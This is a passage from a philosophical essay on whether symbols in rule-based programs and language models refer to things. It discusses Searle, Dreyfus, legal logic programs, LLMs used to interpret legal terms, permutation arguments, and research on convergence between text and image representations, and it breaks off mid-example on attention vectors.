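Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had built some of the first AI programs, gave the classic defence of symbols in a lecture published in 1976. They held that a physical system that stores and transforms symbols has everything it needs for intelligence. In their account, a symbol designates an object if having the symbol lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.

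By this standard, symbols in ordinary programs are more than empty marks. The park program can use the symbol "Vehicle" to find the definition and apply the ban, so the symbol at least designates something inside the computer. It is less clear whether it designates vehicles. If a clerk types in the facts, the program's behaviour depends on vehicles only through the clerk, and the program affects vehicles only if a keeper acts on its output.

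Suppose the town replaces the clerk and the keeper with equipment. A coil under the path detects motors, a camera detects people, and a gate closes whenever the program derives that a vehicle is approaching. The program's behaviour now depends on vehicles and affects them. If we rename the symbol G0042, the gate will still close in front of motorcycles, so any connection between the symbol and motorcycles can't come from a reader's knowledge of English. Robots of this kind are as old as the criticism. Shakey, which researchers in California developed between 1966 and 1972, used a camera to update a symbolic description of rooms and boxes, planned with that description, and pushed the actual boxes.

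Searle argued that giving a robot a camera would only send more characters into the room, and the man inside wouldn't know where they came from. This is a good reply about whether the man understands, but a weaker one about what the symbols mean. On a view like Jerry Fodor's, a symbol is about fish because of its connection with fish, and nobody inside the system has to know about that connection. Which connections are enough is a hard question for every theory of reference. For example, a coil built to detect motors also responds to metal prams. We could say that its signal means motors because the designer built it to detect them, but then the designer may again be supplying the meaning.

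### Dreyfus on relevance

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people can't write down in advance which facts matter in which situations. This objection would apply even to a program with perfect sensors. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, its past races and its jockey. But the horse might be allergic to a plant beside the track, or the jockey might have quarrelled with the owner, and such a fact sometimes decides the race.

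The park example has the same problem. The programmer will want to exempt ambulances, but probably not an ambulance whose crew has stopped for ice cream. If she exempts only ambulances on emergency calls, the rule still bars a passing driver who is bringing a doctor to the patient in his own car. She could keep adding exceptions indefinitely, but Dreyfus also saw a regress. Before applying a rule, the program has to determine that the rule is relevant to the situation. If it uses another rule to determine that, it has to determine when that rule applies, and so on. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they have bodies and purposes and are already involved in a situation, so they notice what matters without consulting a rule.

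AI researchers responded with default rules, which a program applies unless it finds a reason not to. Given the rule "Vehicles are banned unless there is evidence of an exemption", a program can conclude that a vehicle is banned without first ruling out every possible exemption, and withdraw that conclusion if new facts provide such evidence. This stops one regress, but a person still has to specify what counts as evidence of an exemption.

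Some researchers who had worked on such systems lost confidence in the larger project. In 1978 Patrick Hayes had proposed an all-out effort to write common-sense knowledge in formal logic. McDermott (1987) argued against that programme in *A critique of pure reason*, saying that too little of ordinary reasoning is deduction. This supports Dreyfus on explicit rules, but Dreyfus's regress argument doesn't rule out a finite system that responds to relevance. The human brain presumably does so without looking up rules, and another system could too.

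### Law as a test case

Law is a fair test of these arguments, because lawyers write finite rules in words and then apply them to cases that nobody foresaw. The standard example is H. L. A. Hart's rule "no vehicles in the park". As *Closing the Loop* (2026) summarises his view, legal rules have a core of settled meaning, which here includes cars, and a penumbra of doubt, which includes toy cars and bicycles and where judges must use discretion. The paper also credits Hart with the war memorial example, but it comes from his critic Lon Fuller, who asked in 1958 whether the rule would stop local patriots from mounting a military truck in the park as a memorial. Fuller argued that studying the word "vehicle" can't settle the question, because we have to ask what the rule is for.

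In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues tested how much of a real statute a computer could apply. In the summer of 1983 Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into rules for the programming language Prolog, without help from lawyers. By December, a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory was running about 150 of the roughly 500 rules. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from that conclusion to its conditions, checking whether he was born in the United Kingdom, whether the Act already applied on that date, and whether one of his parents was a citizen or settled in the country. It replaces each defined term with its definition until only undefined terms remain, then looks for the answer in its data or asks the user.

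Some of these undefined terms are vague, such as the Act's phrase "of good character." Sergot and colleagues chose the simplest treatment, which has the program assume that a vague term applies and state the assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." The program never decides whether anyone's character is good, which is exactly the division of labour that the critics described.

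Other parts of the project support the defenders of rules. Under the Act, a woman is the "mother" of all her children, but a man is the "father" of his legitimate children only. Illegitimate children can become legitimate when their parents marry, so the team had to change "is a parent of" throughout the program to "is a parent of, on a given date". The correct meaning of "father" comes from its stipulated definition and the rules that use it, and a reader who relied on the everyday meaning would misread the program's answers.

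The Act also contains a default rule. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Writing the rules in logic helped Sergot and colleagues find an unforeseen case. Somebody might later identify the parents and find that neither was a citizen or settled in the country when the child was born. The child would then lose a citizenship that the Act had already conferred. The drafters seem to have made no provision for this, and writing the rules in logic didn't resolve it.

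Their program generally treated whatever it couldn't prove as false. With that convention, the park program would infer that the memorial tank is not a vehicle because nobody had recorded that it carries anyone. Only the treatment of missing facts would have changed, not the definition or the recorded facts. So what a program concludes about a symbol depends on its inference procedure as well as its stored statements.

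### Reasons and precedents

Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, observe that the nationality program allows open texture only in its undefined terms. The program treats a phrase like "good cause for a late claim" the same way as "over 65 years old", and two users may answer the same question about similar people differently. Bench-Capon and Visser find this too limited because much legal reasoning consists of resolving hard cases.

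They describe several attempts to do better. One is to write some conditions that are enough for a concept to apply and others that are enough for it not to apply. The program gives no verdict on cases that meet neither. In the park example, cars could meet the first set, prams the second, and bicycles neither. If the two sets overlap, the program can present arguments for both sides. Jaap Hage developed a logic in which such conditions are reasons that can outweigh one another, and several weak reasons can together defeat a strong one. Ada's motor would be a reason to ban her scooter, and her need for it would be a reason to let her in.

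Other programs reason from precedents instead of definitions. HYPO, a program for disputes about trade secrets, compares a new case with old ones along what its designer called dimensions, such as the number of people who knew the secret. The more people who knew, the weaker the claim that someone stole it. If an earlier plaintiff won even though ten people knew, a new plaintiff whose secret only five people knew has at least as good a case on that dimension. A park version might compare Ada's scooter with a wheelchair that the keepers once admitted and a motorcycle that they turned away.

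HYPO is a counterexample to the critics' claim that a symbol in a program with explicit rules merely abbreviates a definition. It stores no necessary and sufficient conditions for winning a trade secrets case. But it can compare cases only along dimensions that someone has given it, and Dreyfus's objection applies to this limit. If a new case depends on a consideration that nobody has encoded, HYPO can't take it into account.

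*XAI-LAW* (2026) presents a logic program that has to distinguish robbery from snatch theft. The distinction depends on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body. No objective scale exists for this, so the program produces a separate solution for each possible degree. If a photograph shows a gap between the victim's handbag and her waist, the user adds a constraint that eliminates some of the solutions. The program works out the consequences of each reading, and people supply the evidence and judgement needed to choose between them.

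### Asking a language model what a word means

Language models will apply a term even when nobody has defined it for them, and some American judges have consulted them about what words mean. In one case, the question was whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline, and Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that Judge Joshua Deahl, in an animal-cruelty case, asked a language model whether a dog would be harmed if its owner shut it in a car for over an hour when it was 98 degrees Fahrenheit outside. Supporters hope that a model trained on so much ordinary writing will reflect how most people understand a word better than one judge with a dictionary would.

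In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 138 invented insurance disputes that more than 1,300 people had already judged. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine different wordings, for example by asking whether the customer "is covered" or "is not covered". Models reached the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Three small models gave the same answer to every dispute when the question was in its simplest form.

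GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, did better than these results suggest. One of the nine wordings, whether you disagree that somebody is not covered, confuses people as well. GPT-4 gave the same answer under at least seven of the wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. With the simplest wording and a threshold fitted to the human answers, its probabilities matched the human majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for a procedure that always answers "covered". It also made some strange errors. When a sculptor's bathtub full of paint leaked through her floor, GPT-4's answer strongly favoured a payout under a policy for escapes of water, but only 17% of people favoured one.

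The models in that study are now old. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones and agree with people to some extent, but can still give implausible yes-or-no answers. Kruse (2026) offers more favourable evidence. He had GPT-4o play the part of each of the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about the word "vehicle" and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and the real answers. This doesn't prove that the answers match, and GPT-4o may have seen the survey's results in training, a problem Kruse discusses, because they were public long before its release. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) is relevant to Fuller's point because it found that models' judgements of whether somebody had broken a rule depended on both the rule's text and its purpose, as people's do. Changing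 the instructions shifted the scores but didn't remove this pattern.

It is less clear what such answers measure. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, objects to researchers who report a "probability" that a bicycle is a vehicle under Hart's rule, since the figure is only the probability that GPT will answer yes. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that models imitate what people have written about the meanings of words, in dictionaries and online discussions, instead of drawing on how people use those words. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), legislators deliberately write "reasonable" or "fair" to leave a decision to the courts. Predicting how the public uses these words, even perfectly, would not make that decision.

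Researchers have also tried to combine the two kinds of system by having language models translate legal texts into logic. *Know Your Limits* (2026) identifies the translation as the main bottleneck and connects its results with an older worry that formal versions of a law lose the law's flexibility. *Closing the Loop* proposes a more modest approach to open-textured terms, verifying the structure of an argument. Even if no program can prove that a scooter is a vehicle, a program can check that the argument addresses every required factor in the right order.

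### How far the critics' argument reaches

The critics have a strong case about what a rule-based program contributes. In the park program, the written definition and the stored definition are the same text. The symbol also has a role in the rule that bans vehicles, but that rule is just another stored statement. HYPO has no such definition, but it too relies on a finite record of cases and a finite list of dimensions. The renaming test is a good way to refute the claim that a concept in such a program means more than everything written into it.

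The argument does not show that the symbol's content is limited to past occurrences. The park program will classify an electric unicycle that no one has built yet, and Searle's rule book covers questions no one has asked. Dreyfus adds that the rules may give the wrong result in new cases, as they did with Ada's scooter. The definition also settles a new case only after a clerk or sensor has determined whether the thing has a motor and carries someone.

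The critics' own argument implies that a symbol's content depends on more than what is inside the program. They say that readers, not the stored statements, make "Vehicle" mean vehicles, so if the symbol is about vehicles, something outside the program makes it so. Searle and Harnad deny that a program that only manipulates symbols has such content independently of its readers. They seem right about the version in which a clerk types in the facts. The claim that the version with the coil, the camera and the gate has such content is harder to dismiss, because that version would keep stopping motorcycles even if everyone who knew what "G0042" stood for had left the town.

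## What relations among symbols can settle on their own

The park program connects "Vehicle" with only a few other symbols, so a stranger could easily take the symbols to be about something else. A language model connects "vehicle" with "roads", "insurance", "drivers", "fuel" and thousands of other words. Perhaps a symbol with enough connections can get its meaning from them after all.

Conceptual role semantics is the theory that a concept's content is its place in a web of inferences and associations. The theory works best for words like "and". Someone who infers "it is red and fast" from "it is red" and "it is fast", and infers each of those from "it is red and fast", knows what "and" means, and there seems to be nothing more to learn about it. The pattern for "vehicle" is larger and looser, and includes expecting a vehicle to carry people or goods, to need steering, and to break down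 now and then. The theory also explains why "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" differ in content although they name the same man, since people connect the two names with different beliefs.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied the theory to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that words don't in general get their meaning from reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, because people understand many terms that refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine". On their view, human concepts get their meaning from relations among internal states, and language models probably have some of the same relations among their own states. If so, we have to examine how a model's states relate to each other to decide whether they have meaning, and not just look at its training data or its goal of predicting words.

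An old objection to this view is that people could hardly ever share a concept. If the whole web fixes the content of "vehicle", a woman who learns something new about ferries changes every concept she has. Defenders usually answer that two roles can be similar without being identical, though they have to explain which connections matter most. But even if two speakers shared the same web, something would still have to connect their word "vehicle" with vehicles.

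### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language, such as written marks, cannot learn what the language means. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and studies the patterns in the messages until it can predict the replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its small talk is convincing, but when the islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for an opinion, the octopus has never come across a coconut and can't work out what the device would do.

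Bender and Koller claim both that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to and that its replies will therefore reveal this. If meaning consists of identifying objects in the world, a system with no access to those objects obviously lacks it, but they also deny that such a system could imitate understanding. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction.

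The claim about imitation has held up poorly, since chatbots can discuss the design of a catapult at length. Language models are trained on physics textbooks and probably on instructions for building catapults, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. But this success doesn't refute the claim about reference, because a system could give excellent answers about coconuts without anything connecting its word "coconut" to the fruit.

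### Moving every object at once

A small example shows why more text doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a yard contains a truck, a car and a bench. The truck and the car are vehicles, the car and the bench are red, and the truck is towing the car. A simple language has three names, "Alpha", "Beta" and "Gamma", the predicates "Vehicle" and "Red", and the relation "Tows".

We can replace every object in the language's interpretation with another one. The car replaces the truck wherever the truck appeared, the bench replaces the car, and the truck replaces the bench.

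| Symbol | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | the truck | the car |
| Beta | the car | the bench |
| Gamma | the bench | the truck |
| Vehicle | the truck and the car | the car and the bench |
| Red | the car and the bench | the bench and the truck |
| Tows | the truck to the car | the car to the bench |

On the new interpretation, "Vehicle" applies to a bench and not to a truck, but every sentence of the language has the same truth value as before.

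| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha is a vehicle | The truck is one of the truck and the car | The car is one of the car and the bench | True on both |
| Gamma is a vehicle | The bench is not one of the truck and the car | The truck is not one of the car and the bench | False on both |
| Alpha tows Beta | "Tows" relates the truck to the car | "Tows" relates the car to the bench | True on both |
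| Every vehicle is red | The truck is an exception | The car is an exception | False on both |
| A vehicle tows something red | The truck and the car are an instance | The car and the bench are an instance | True on both |

The same holds for sentences of any length. Let π be the replacement, so that π(truck) is the car. If *a* is the object that a name stood for and P is the set that a predicate applied to, then

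a ∈ P if and only if π(a) ∈ π(P)

because π never sends two objects to the same place. Relations work the same way, with pairs of objects instead of single ones. So every simple sentence keeps its truth value. The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, so these sentences keep theirs too. "Something is red and a vehicle" is true if at least one object fits, and π turns every object that fitted before into one that fits now. Since π also reaches every object in the yard, sentences with "every" are safe as well.

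Here we keep the symbols and rearrange the objects they refer to, the reverse of what we did in the renaming test. Three objects allow six arrangements, including the ordinary one, and twenty allow more than two quintillion. None of them affects "and", "not" or "every", so the argument doesn't count against the view that inferences alone fix what these words mean.

The two interpretations can agree even when the facts change if we let the new "Red" apply to an object exactly when the object it replaced is red. If somebody paints the car green, "Beta is red" becomes false on the original interpretation, where Beta is the car. It also becomes false on the new one, where Beta is the bench. The bench is still red, but it replaced the car, so the new "Red" no longer applies to it.

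### Putnam, Newman and Lewis

Hilary Putnam gave a general argument of this kind in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), covering all possible worlds as well as the actual one. He reinterpreted the words in "A cat is on a mat" so that what they apply to varies from world to world. In worlds where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees. In worlds where some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual meanings. In worlds where no cat is on a mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks, which makes the sentence false because no cherry is ever on a quark. The reinterpreted sentence is therefore true in exactly the worlds where a cat is on a mat, even though "cat" applies to cherries in our world, which has both cats on mats and cherries on trees.

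The obvious response is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam replied that this claim is itself a sentence, so "cause" and "refers" can be reinterpreted like any other words. His critics answered that the causal connection itself fixes the reference, whether or not anyone describes it. The critics seem right, but their answer relies on something beyond the relations among symbols.

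The argument also applies to people. A person's beliefs about cats would be just as true under the same reinterpretation, so the argument can't show that machines lack something people have. If our word "cat" refers to cats and not to cherries, something besides our inferences is responsible, and we have to ask whether a machine could have it too.

The mathematician Max Newman had raised a related objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things and relations are like. Suppose we know only that the yard contains three things, and that some relation holds from one of them to another and nowhere else. Three teaspoons on a table also fit this description. We can pick two of them and let our relation hold from one to the other, because in mathematics any set of pairs counts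 as a relation. Newman pointed out that any collection of enough things has any structure you like, so if we know only the structure of the world, we know little more than how many things it contains. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

This is a problem for the view that a language model's words are about the world simply because the two share a structure. Unless we limit which relations count, any large enough collection of objects, such as grains of sand, has that structure too.

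The philosopher David Lewis proposed such a limit in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He held that some properties are more natural than others, in that things sharing them really resemble each other. Having a negative charge, for example, is far more natural than being either a teaspoon or a Tuesday. On his view, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best combines making people's sentences true with assigning natural properties to their words. In the yard, the ordinary interpretation of "Tows" is a real physical connection between the truck and the car, while the new one relates two objects that have nothing to do with each other. Lewis's view also answers Newman, since few collections of things have *natural* relations with a given structure.

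We can't identify the natural properties by looking for the words with the shortest definitions, because the length of a definition depends on which words we start with. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) uses Nelson Goodman's example to show this. Something is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. "Bleen" is defined the same way with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need an equally complicated definition to introduce "green". So if green is the more natural property, that is a fact about the world and not about our vocabulary. Such facts can affect what a speaker means even if she doesn't know them, so Lewis's limit would work for a language model's words as well as for ours. However, it does more to settle what "electron" means than what "vehicle" means, since vehicles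 have no common underlying nature.

### What a learner can recover from text

A learner might still discover which expressions have the same value, even if it can't tell what the value is. Merrill and colleagues studied this possibility in programming languages. Programmers test their code with lines such as "assert x == 3", which stop the program if the two sides differ. Since programmers mostly write tests they expect to pass, a large body of code contains a lot of evidence about which expressions are equal.

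Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner with perfect access to this evidence. It can choose two expressions and a surrounding context, and an oracle tells it whether the two have the same value there. The learner must produce a representation of each expression after a finite number of questions. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, must then use two of these representations to decide whether their expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner succeeds only if the second program never makes a mistake.

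This is possible if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Sums of whole numbers are an example, since 2+6 is always 8. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each one equals the expression. It stops at the first string that does, and that string's position in the order becomes the expression's representation. For 2+6, 4+4 and 8, the learner stops at the string "8", so all three get the same number. No expression with a different value gets that number. The search always ends, because at worst the learner reaches the expression itself.

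This theorem is consistent with the permutation argument. The learner finds out that 2+6 and 4+4 have the same value, but not that this value is eight. The oracle would give all the same answers if we permuted the numbers and reinterpreted the plus sign to match.

In languages that aren't transparent, the method can fail. Merrill and colleagues describe programs that check whether a number *n*, written in the program, is smaller than a number *M*, which the learner doesn't know. *M* may also be infinite, in which case the answer is always "True". Suppose the learner tries *n* = 5, 80 and 1,000, and the check equals "True" each time. This fits an infinite *M*, but also an *M* of 1,001, which would make the check false at 2,000. The learner can try only finitely many numbers, so some finite *M* would always have produced the same answers. It therefore gives the check the same representation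 in the language with that *M* and the language with an infinite *M*, and the second program goes wrong in one of them.

The proof depends on strict conditions. If *n* can't exceed a million, the learner can find out all it needs about *M* with about twenty questions, by halving the range each time. The proof also allows no errors. A human programmer limited to the same questions would also fail, so the proof shows a limit on what any learner can establish from this kind of evidence. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural language, though they suspect it is harder, since the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on what the speaker is pointing at.

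English isn't transparent, since someone can believe that Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* without believing that Eric Blair did. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the theory on neural networks. Models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language learned to evaluate those expressions and to compare their values consistently. Models had more difficulty with languages that lacked transparency.

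Merrill and other co-authors later turned to entailment, the relation that holds between two sentences when the truth of one guarantees the truth of the other. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) assumes that speakers follow principles described by the philosopher Paul Grice: they try to be informative and to avoid unnecessary effort. Such a speaker has little reason to say "Ada bought a red van. Ada bought a vehicle", because the second sentence adds nothing to the first. This redundancy should show up in the probabilities of texts. Let p(xy) be the probability of a text that consists of sentence x followed by sentence y, and let $ mark the end of a text. If x entails y, then

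log p(xy) − log p(x$) = log p(yy) − log p(y$)

The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x, and the right side compares saying y twice with saying it once. The effort of saying y is the same on both sides, so the equation tests only whether y adds information. If x entails y, adding y after x adds no more information than repeating y. "Ada sold her bicycle" fails the test because a speaker is more likely to add it after the sentence about the van than to say it twice. An ideal language model would give the correct values for all these probabilities, so we could use them to work out which sentences entail which.

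*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) found that a test based on real models' probabilities could detect entailment better than chance, but only when the test worked in the opposite direction to the theory. The likely reason is that people don't avoid redundancy as strictly as the theory assumes. When we summarise, explain or draw conclusions, we often write sentences that follow from what we have just written. The models had apparently learned something about entailment, though not in the way the proof described.

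Even a perfect test for entailment wouldn't show what "vehicle" refers to. If every van is a vehicle and we swap all the objects as we did in the yard, "vehicle" still applies to everything that "van" now applies to. We can learn from text alone which expressions are equal and which sentences follow from which, but every permutation of the objects preserves these relations.

### Comparing text models with image models

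A second set of representations could narrow the choice. Suppose a vision system detects which objects in the yard are vehicles, which are red, and which one is towing which. We want to match the three names in the text with the three objects. The text describes Alpha as a vehicle that isn't red, Beta as a red vehicle, and Gamma as red but not a vehicle. Only one of the six possible matches fits the vision system's output.

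We don't even have to say which word goes with which visual category. If "Vehicle" went with the system's category of red things and "Red" with its category of vehicles, Alpha would have to be the bench, and the bench would have to be towing the car. The match is unique as long as each word must go with a category that the vision system uses. That requirement rules out arbitrary sets of objects, much as Lewis's restriction to natural properties does.

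Researchers have looked for such matches between real networks trained separately on text and on images. They can't compare the vectors directly, because two training runs of the same model usually give different numbers for "cat". Ramidi and Scharp explain that the information lies in how a vector relates to the others, and there are several ways to compare these relations.

- Representational similarity analysis measures how similar each pair of items is within each model, then correlates the two lists. If vans are closest to lorries, further from canoes and furthest from sonnets in both models, the lists agree to that extent.
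- Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, also uses the similarities among all the items, but mostly reflects the few directions in which the items vary most.
- Procrustes analysis rotates and rescales one space to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining distance.
- The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at close neighbours. For each item *i*, it takes the *k* nearest items in each model and counts how many they share:

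sᵢ = (number of shared neighbours) / k

The final score is the average over all items. With *k* = 10, two models that share an average of two neighbours per item score 0.2. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where *n* is the number of items.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola claimed that networks with different training data and goals are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They compared text and image models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, measuring how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours in one model were also among its 10 nearest in the other. More capable language models agreed better with image models.

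They also gave a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the world is a series of events, and that text and images each record every event in their own code, without losing anything. For any two events *a* and *b*, a model could learn how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

If lorries appear in 1% of scenes and roads in 10%, they would appear together in 0.1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.8%, that is 8 times as often. Assuming that words and pictures both fully record the same scenes, this ratio is the same whichever we count, so ideal models of either kind would end up with the same geometry. That assumption is far from realistic, because captions leave out most of what a picture contains and pictures cannot record words such as "unless".

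### How much geometry the models share

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two faults in the usual comparisons. CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated vectors, and the score rises with the number of entries in each vector. Some models in these comparisons used vectors with eight times as many entries as there were pictures. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Larger models have more layers, and so more chances to score well by luck.

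To correct both faults, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, repeated the whole comparison many times, and noted a score τ that shuffled data rarely exceeds. They then rescaled the real score *s*:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.17. Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of language and vision models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

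Even the agreement about neighbours may be rough. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that among 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, and two models can agree because neither has a closer match available. With millions of pictures, an image model might pair a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model pairs its caption with a caption about the same make. For one text model and one image model, the score with *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The score for text and images stayed stable only when *k* grew in proportion to the collection, which tests for broad similarity. Longer captions helped up to a point but never closed the gap.

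Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. A fixed *k*, for instance, makes the test harder in a larger collection. They also found that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend because it works on the best match over all layers. When they fixed the layer in advance, calibrated CKA still showed a trend with the size of the language model. They conclude that convergence of the overall geometry "remains open". Strictness also matters in the results of *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), where agreement between text and image models weakens as the required similarity becomes more exact.

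Rough agreement is still enough to match some words with pictures. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which researchers matched a language model's categories with those of an image model without using any paired examples. On a standard set of pictures in ten classes, such as cars and ships, the method classified 51.1% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. According to the permutation argument, every arrangement of the objects is equally good, but this experiment shows that the geometry of actual models favours some arrangements over others. The measurements by Koepke and colleagues suggest that this geometry would help much less in telling one make of car from another.

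### Why a match is not yet reference

Ramidi and Scharp defend a more modest claim than Huh and colleagues do. Their Representational Alignment Hypothesis holds that text, images, sounds and recordings of brain activity share a structure. They take no position on whether this structure is growing or accurate, and they deny that it reveals the fundamental nature of reality. Representations can match even when the thing they represent doesn't exist. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" both have neighbours that mean "snake" and "monster", and pictures of dragons lie close to pictures of snakes and monsters.

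Ramidi and Scharp explain the match by noting that things that occur together in human experience tend to occur together in what people write and photograph, so models trained on either text or images will find similar patterns. The evidence is less independent than it looks, because people produced all of the data. Cameras, for example, record the wavelengths that human eyes can see. Ramidi and Scharp also acknowledge that common training methods may impose some of the shared geometry.

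They think their hypothesis could solve the octopus's problem. With a camera, the octopus could build a space of images, search for a transformation that fits it to the islanders' words, and use that transformation to produce a picture of a coconut without ever having seen one. If Koepke and colleagues are right about fine detail, it might produce a picture of some other fruit. The proposal also depends on the octopus already knowing what its images show. And because the camera gives the octopus a source of information about the world besides the cable, its success would not show that text alone is enough.

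Anders Søgaard, who works on language models and philosophy, has proposed that machines could ground their words by mapping them onto visual representations in this way. One of Eichholtz's three objections in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* is that the methods for aligning the two spaces introduce "semantic contamination". If people supply matched words and pictures to start the process, for instance, they have already connected some of the words with things. Matching without paired examples avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose two sets of categories that correspond.

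Eichholtz also argues that a structural match is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. This seems correct. The name "Alpha" can refer to a truck without resembling it, and a street plan of one town with a regular grid may perfectly fit another town that the person who drew it had never heard of. His remaining objection is that the vectors lack the right history and the right standards of correctness to represent anything. The geometry of trained networks can't settle whether they can have these.

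A structural match can still extend reference established by other means. If a photograph is of a coconut because somebody pointed a camera at one, a good match could connect the word "coconut" with that photograph, and through it with the fruit. If both models had learned only from drawings and stories of dragons, an equally good match would connect the word "dragon" only with pictures of dragons.

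## How training forms concepts without definitions, and how they compare with human ones

Training produces the vectors that researchers compare across text and image models, and these vectors are orderly enough to match some words with pictures. In the 1950s, linguists hypothesised that words with similar meanings appear among similar neighbouring words, which predicts this order. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, describes this as a working hypothesis that researchers adopted to see what would come of it.

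### From prediction to position

The obvious way to test the hypothesis is to count how often each word occurs near every other word, but researchers now mostly train a network to predict words. Word2vec, a widely used program from 2013, hides a word in a sentence, predicts it from the words around it, and adjusts the network's weights to improve the prediction. Each word has its own set of weights, which serve as its vector.

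Suppose the text contains "The lorry broke down on the motorway" and "The van broke down on the motorway", and the program hides "motorway" in both. After a poor guess, training shifts the vector for "lorry" in whatever direction would have made "motorway" more likely. The second sentence shifts the vector for "van" in much the same direction. Over millions of sentences, the two vectors shift in similar ways many times, so they end up close together and far from the vector for "sonnet". Surprisingly, the vectors also improved results on a wide range of language problems that nobody had trained them for, according to Grindrod.

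A language model's starting vectors are of the same sort and stay fixed after training. Grindrod looked up the nearest neighbours of "horse" in BERT, an older Google model that learned by filling in hidden words. They include "horses", "dog", "cattle" and "bike", covering both animals and means of transport, even though BERT contains no statement that a horse is an animal or that people ride it.

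### How "bank" moves with its sentence

A fixed vector can't show which sense of a word a sentence uses. To see how attention deals with this, suppose each word's vector has just two entries, the first for money and the second for water. (Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely has such a clear meaning.) Let "loan" be (2, 0), "river" (0, 2) and "bank" (1, 1).

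Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

We get a · b by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For "bank" and "loan" it is (1 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (1.41 × 2), or about 0.71. It is also 0.71 for "bank" and "river", so the fixed vector for "bank" is equally close to both senses.

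Now take the sentence "The loan came from the bank" and ignore every word except "loan" and "bank". Attention first scores how relevant each word is to "bank". If we use a · b as the score, "loan" gets 2 and "bank" itself also gets 2. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so here each word gets 0.5. The new vector for "bank" is the weighted sum:

0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5)

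The same calculation for "The river burst its bank" gives (0.5, 1.5).

| Sentence | Vector for "bank" | Similarity to "loan" | Similarity to "river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The loan came from the bank | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
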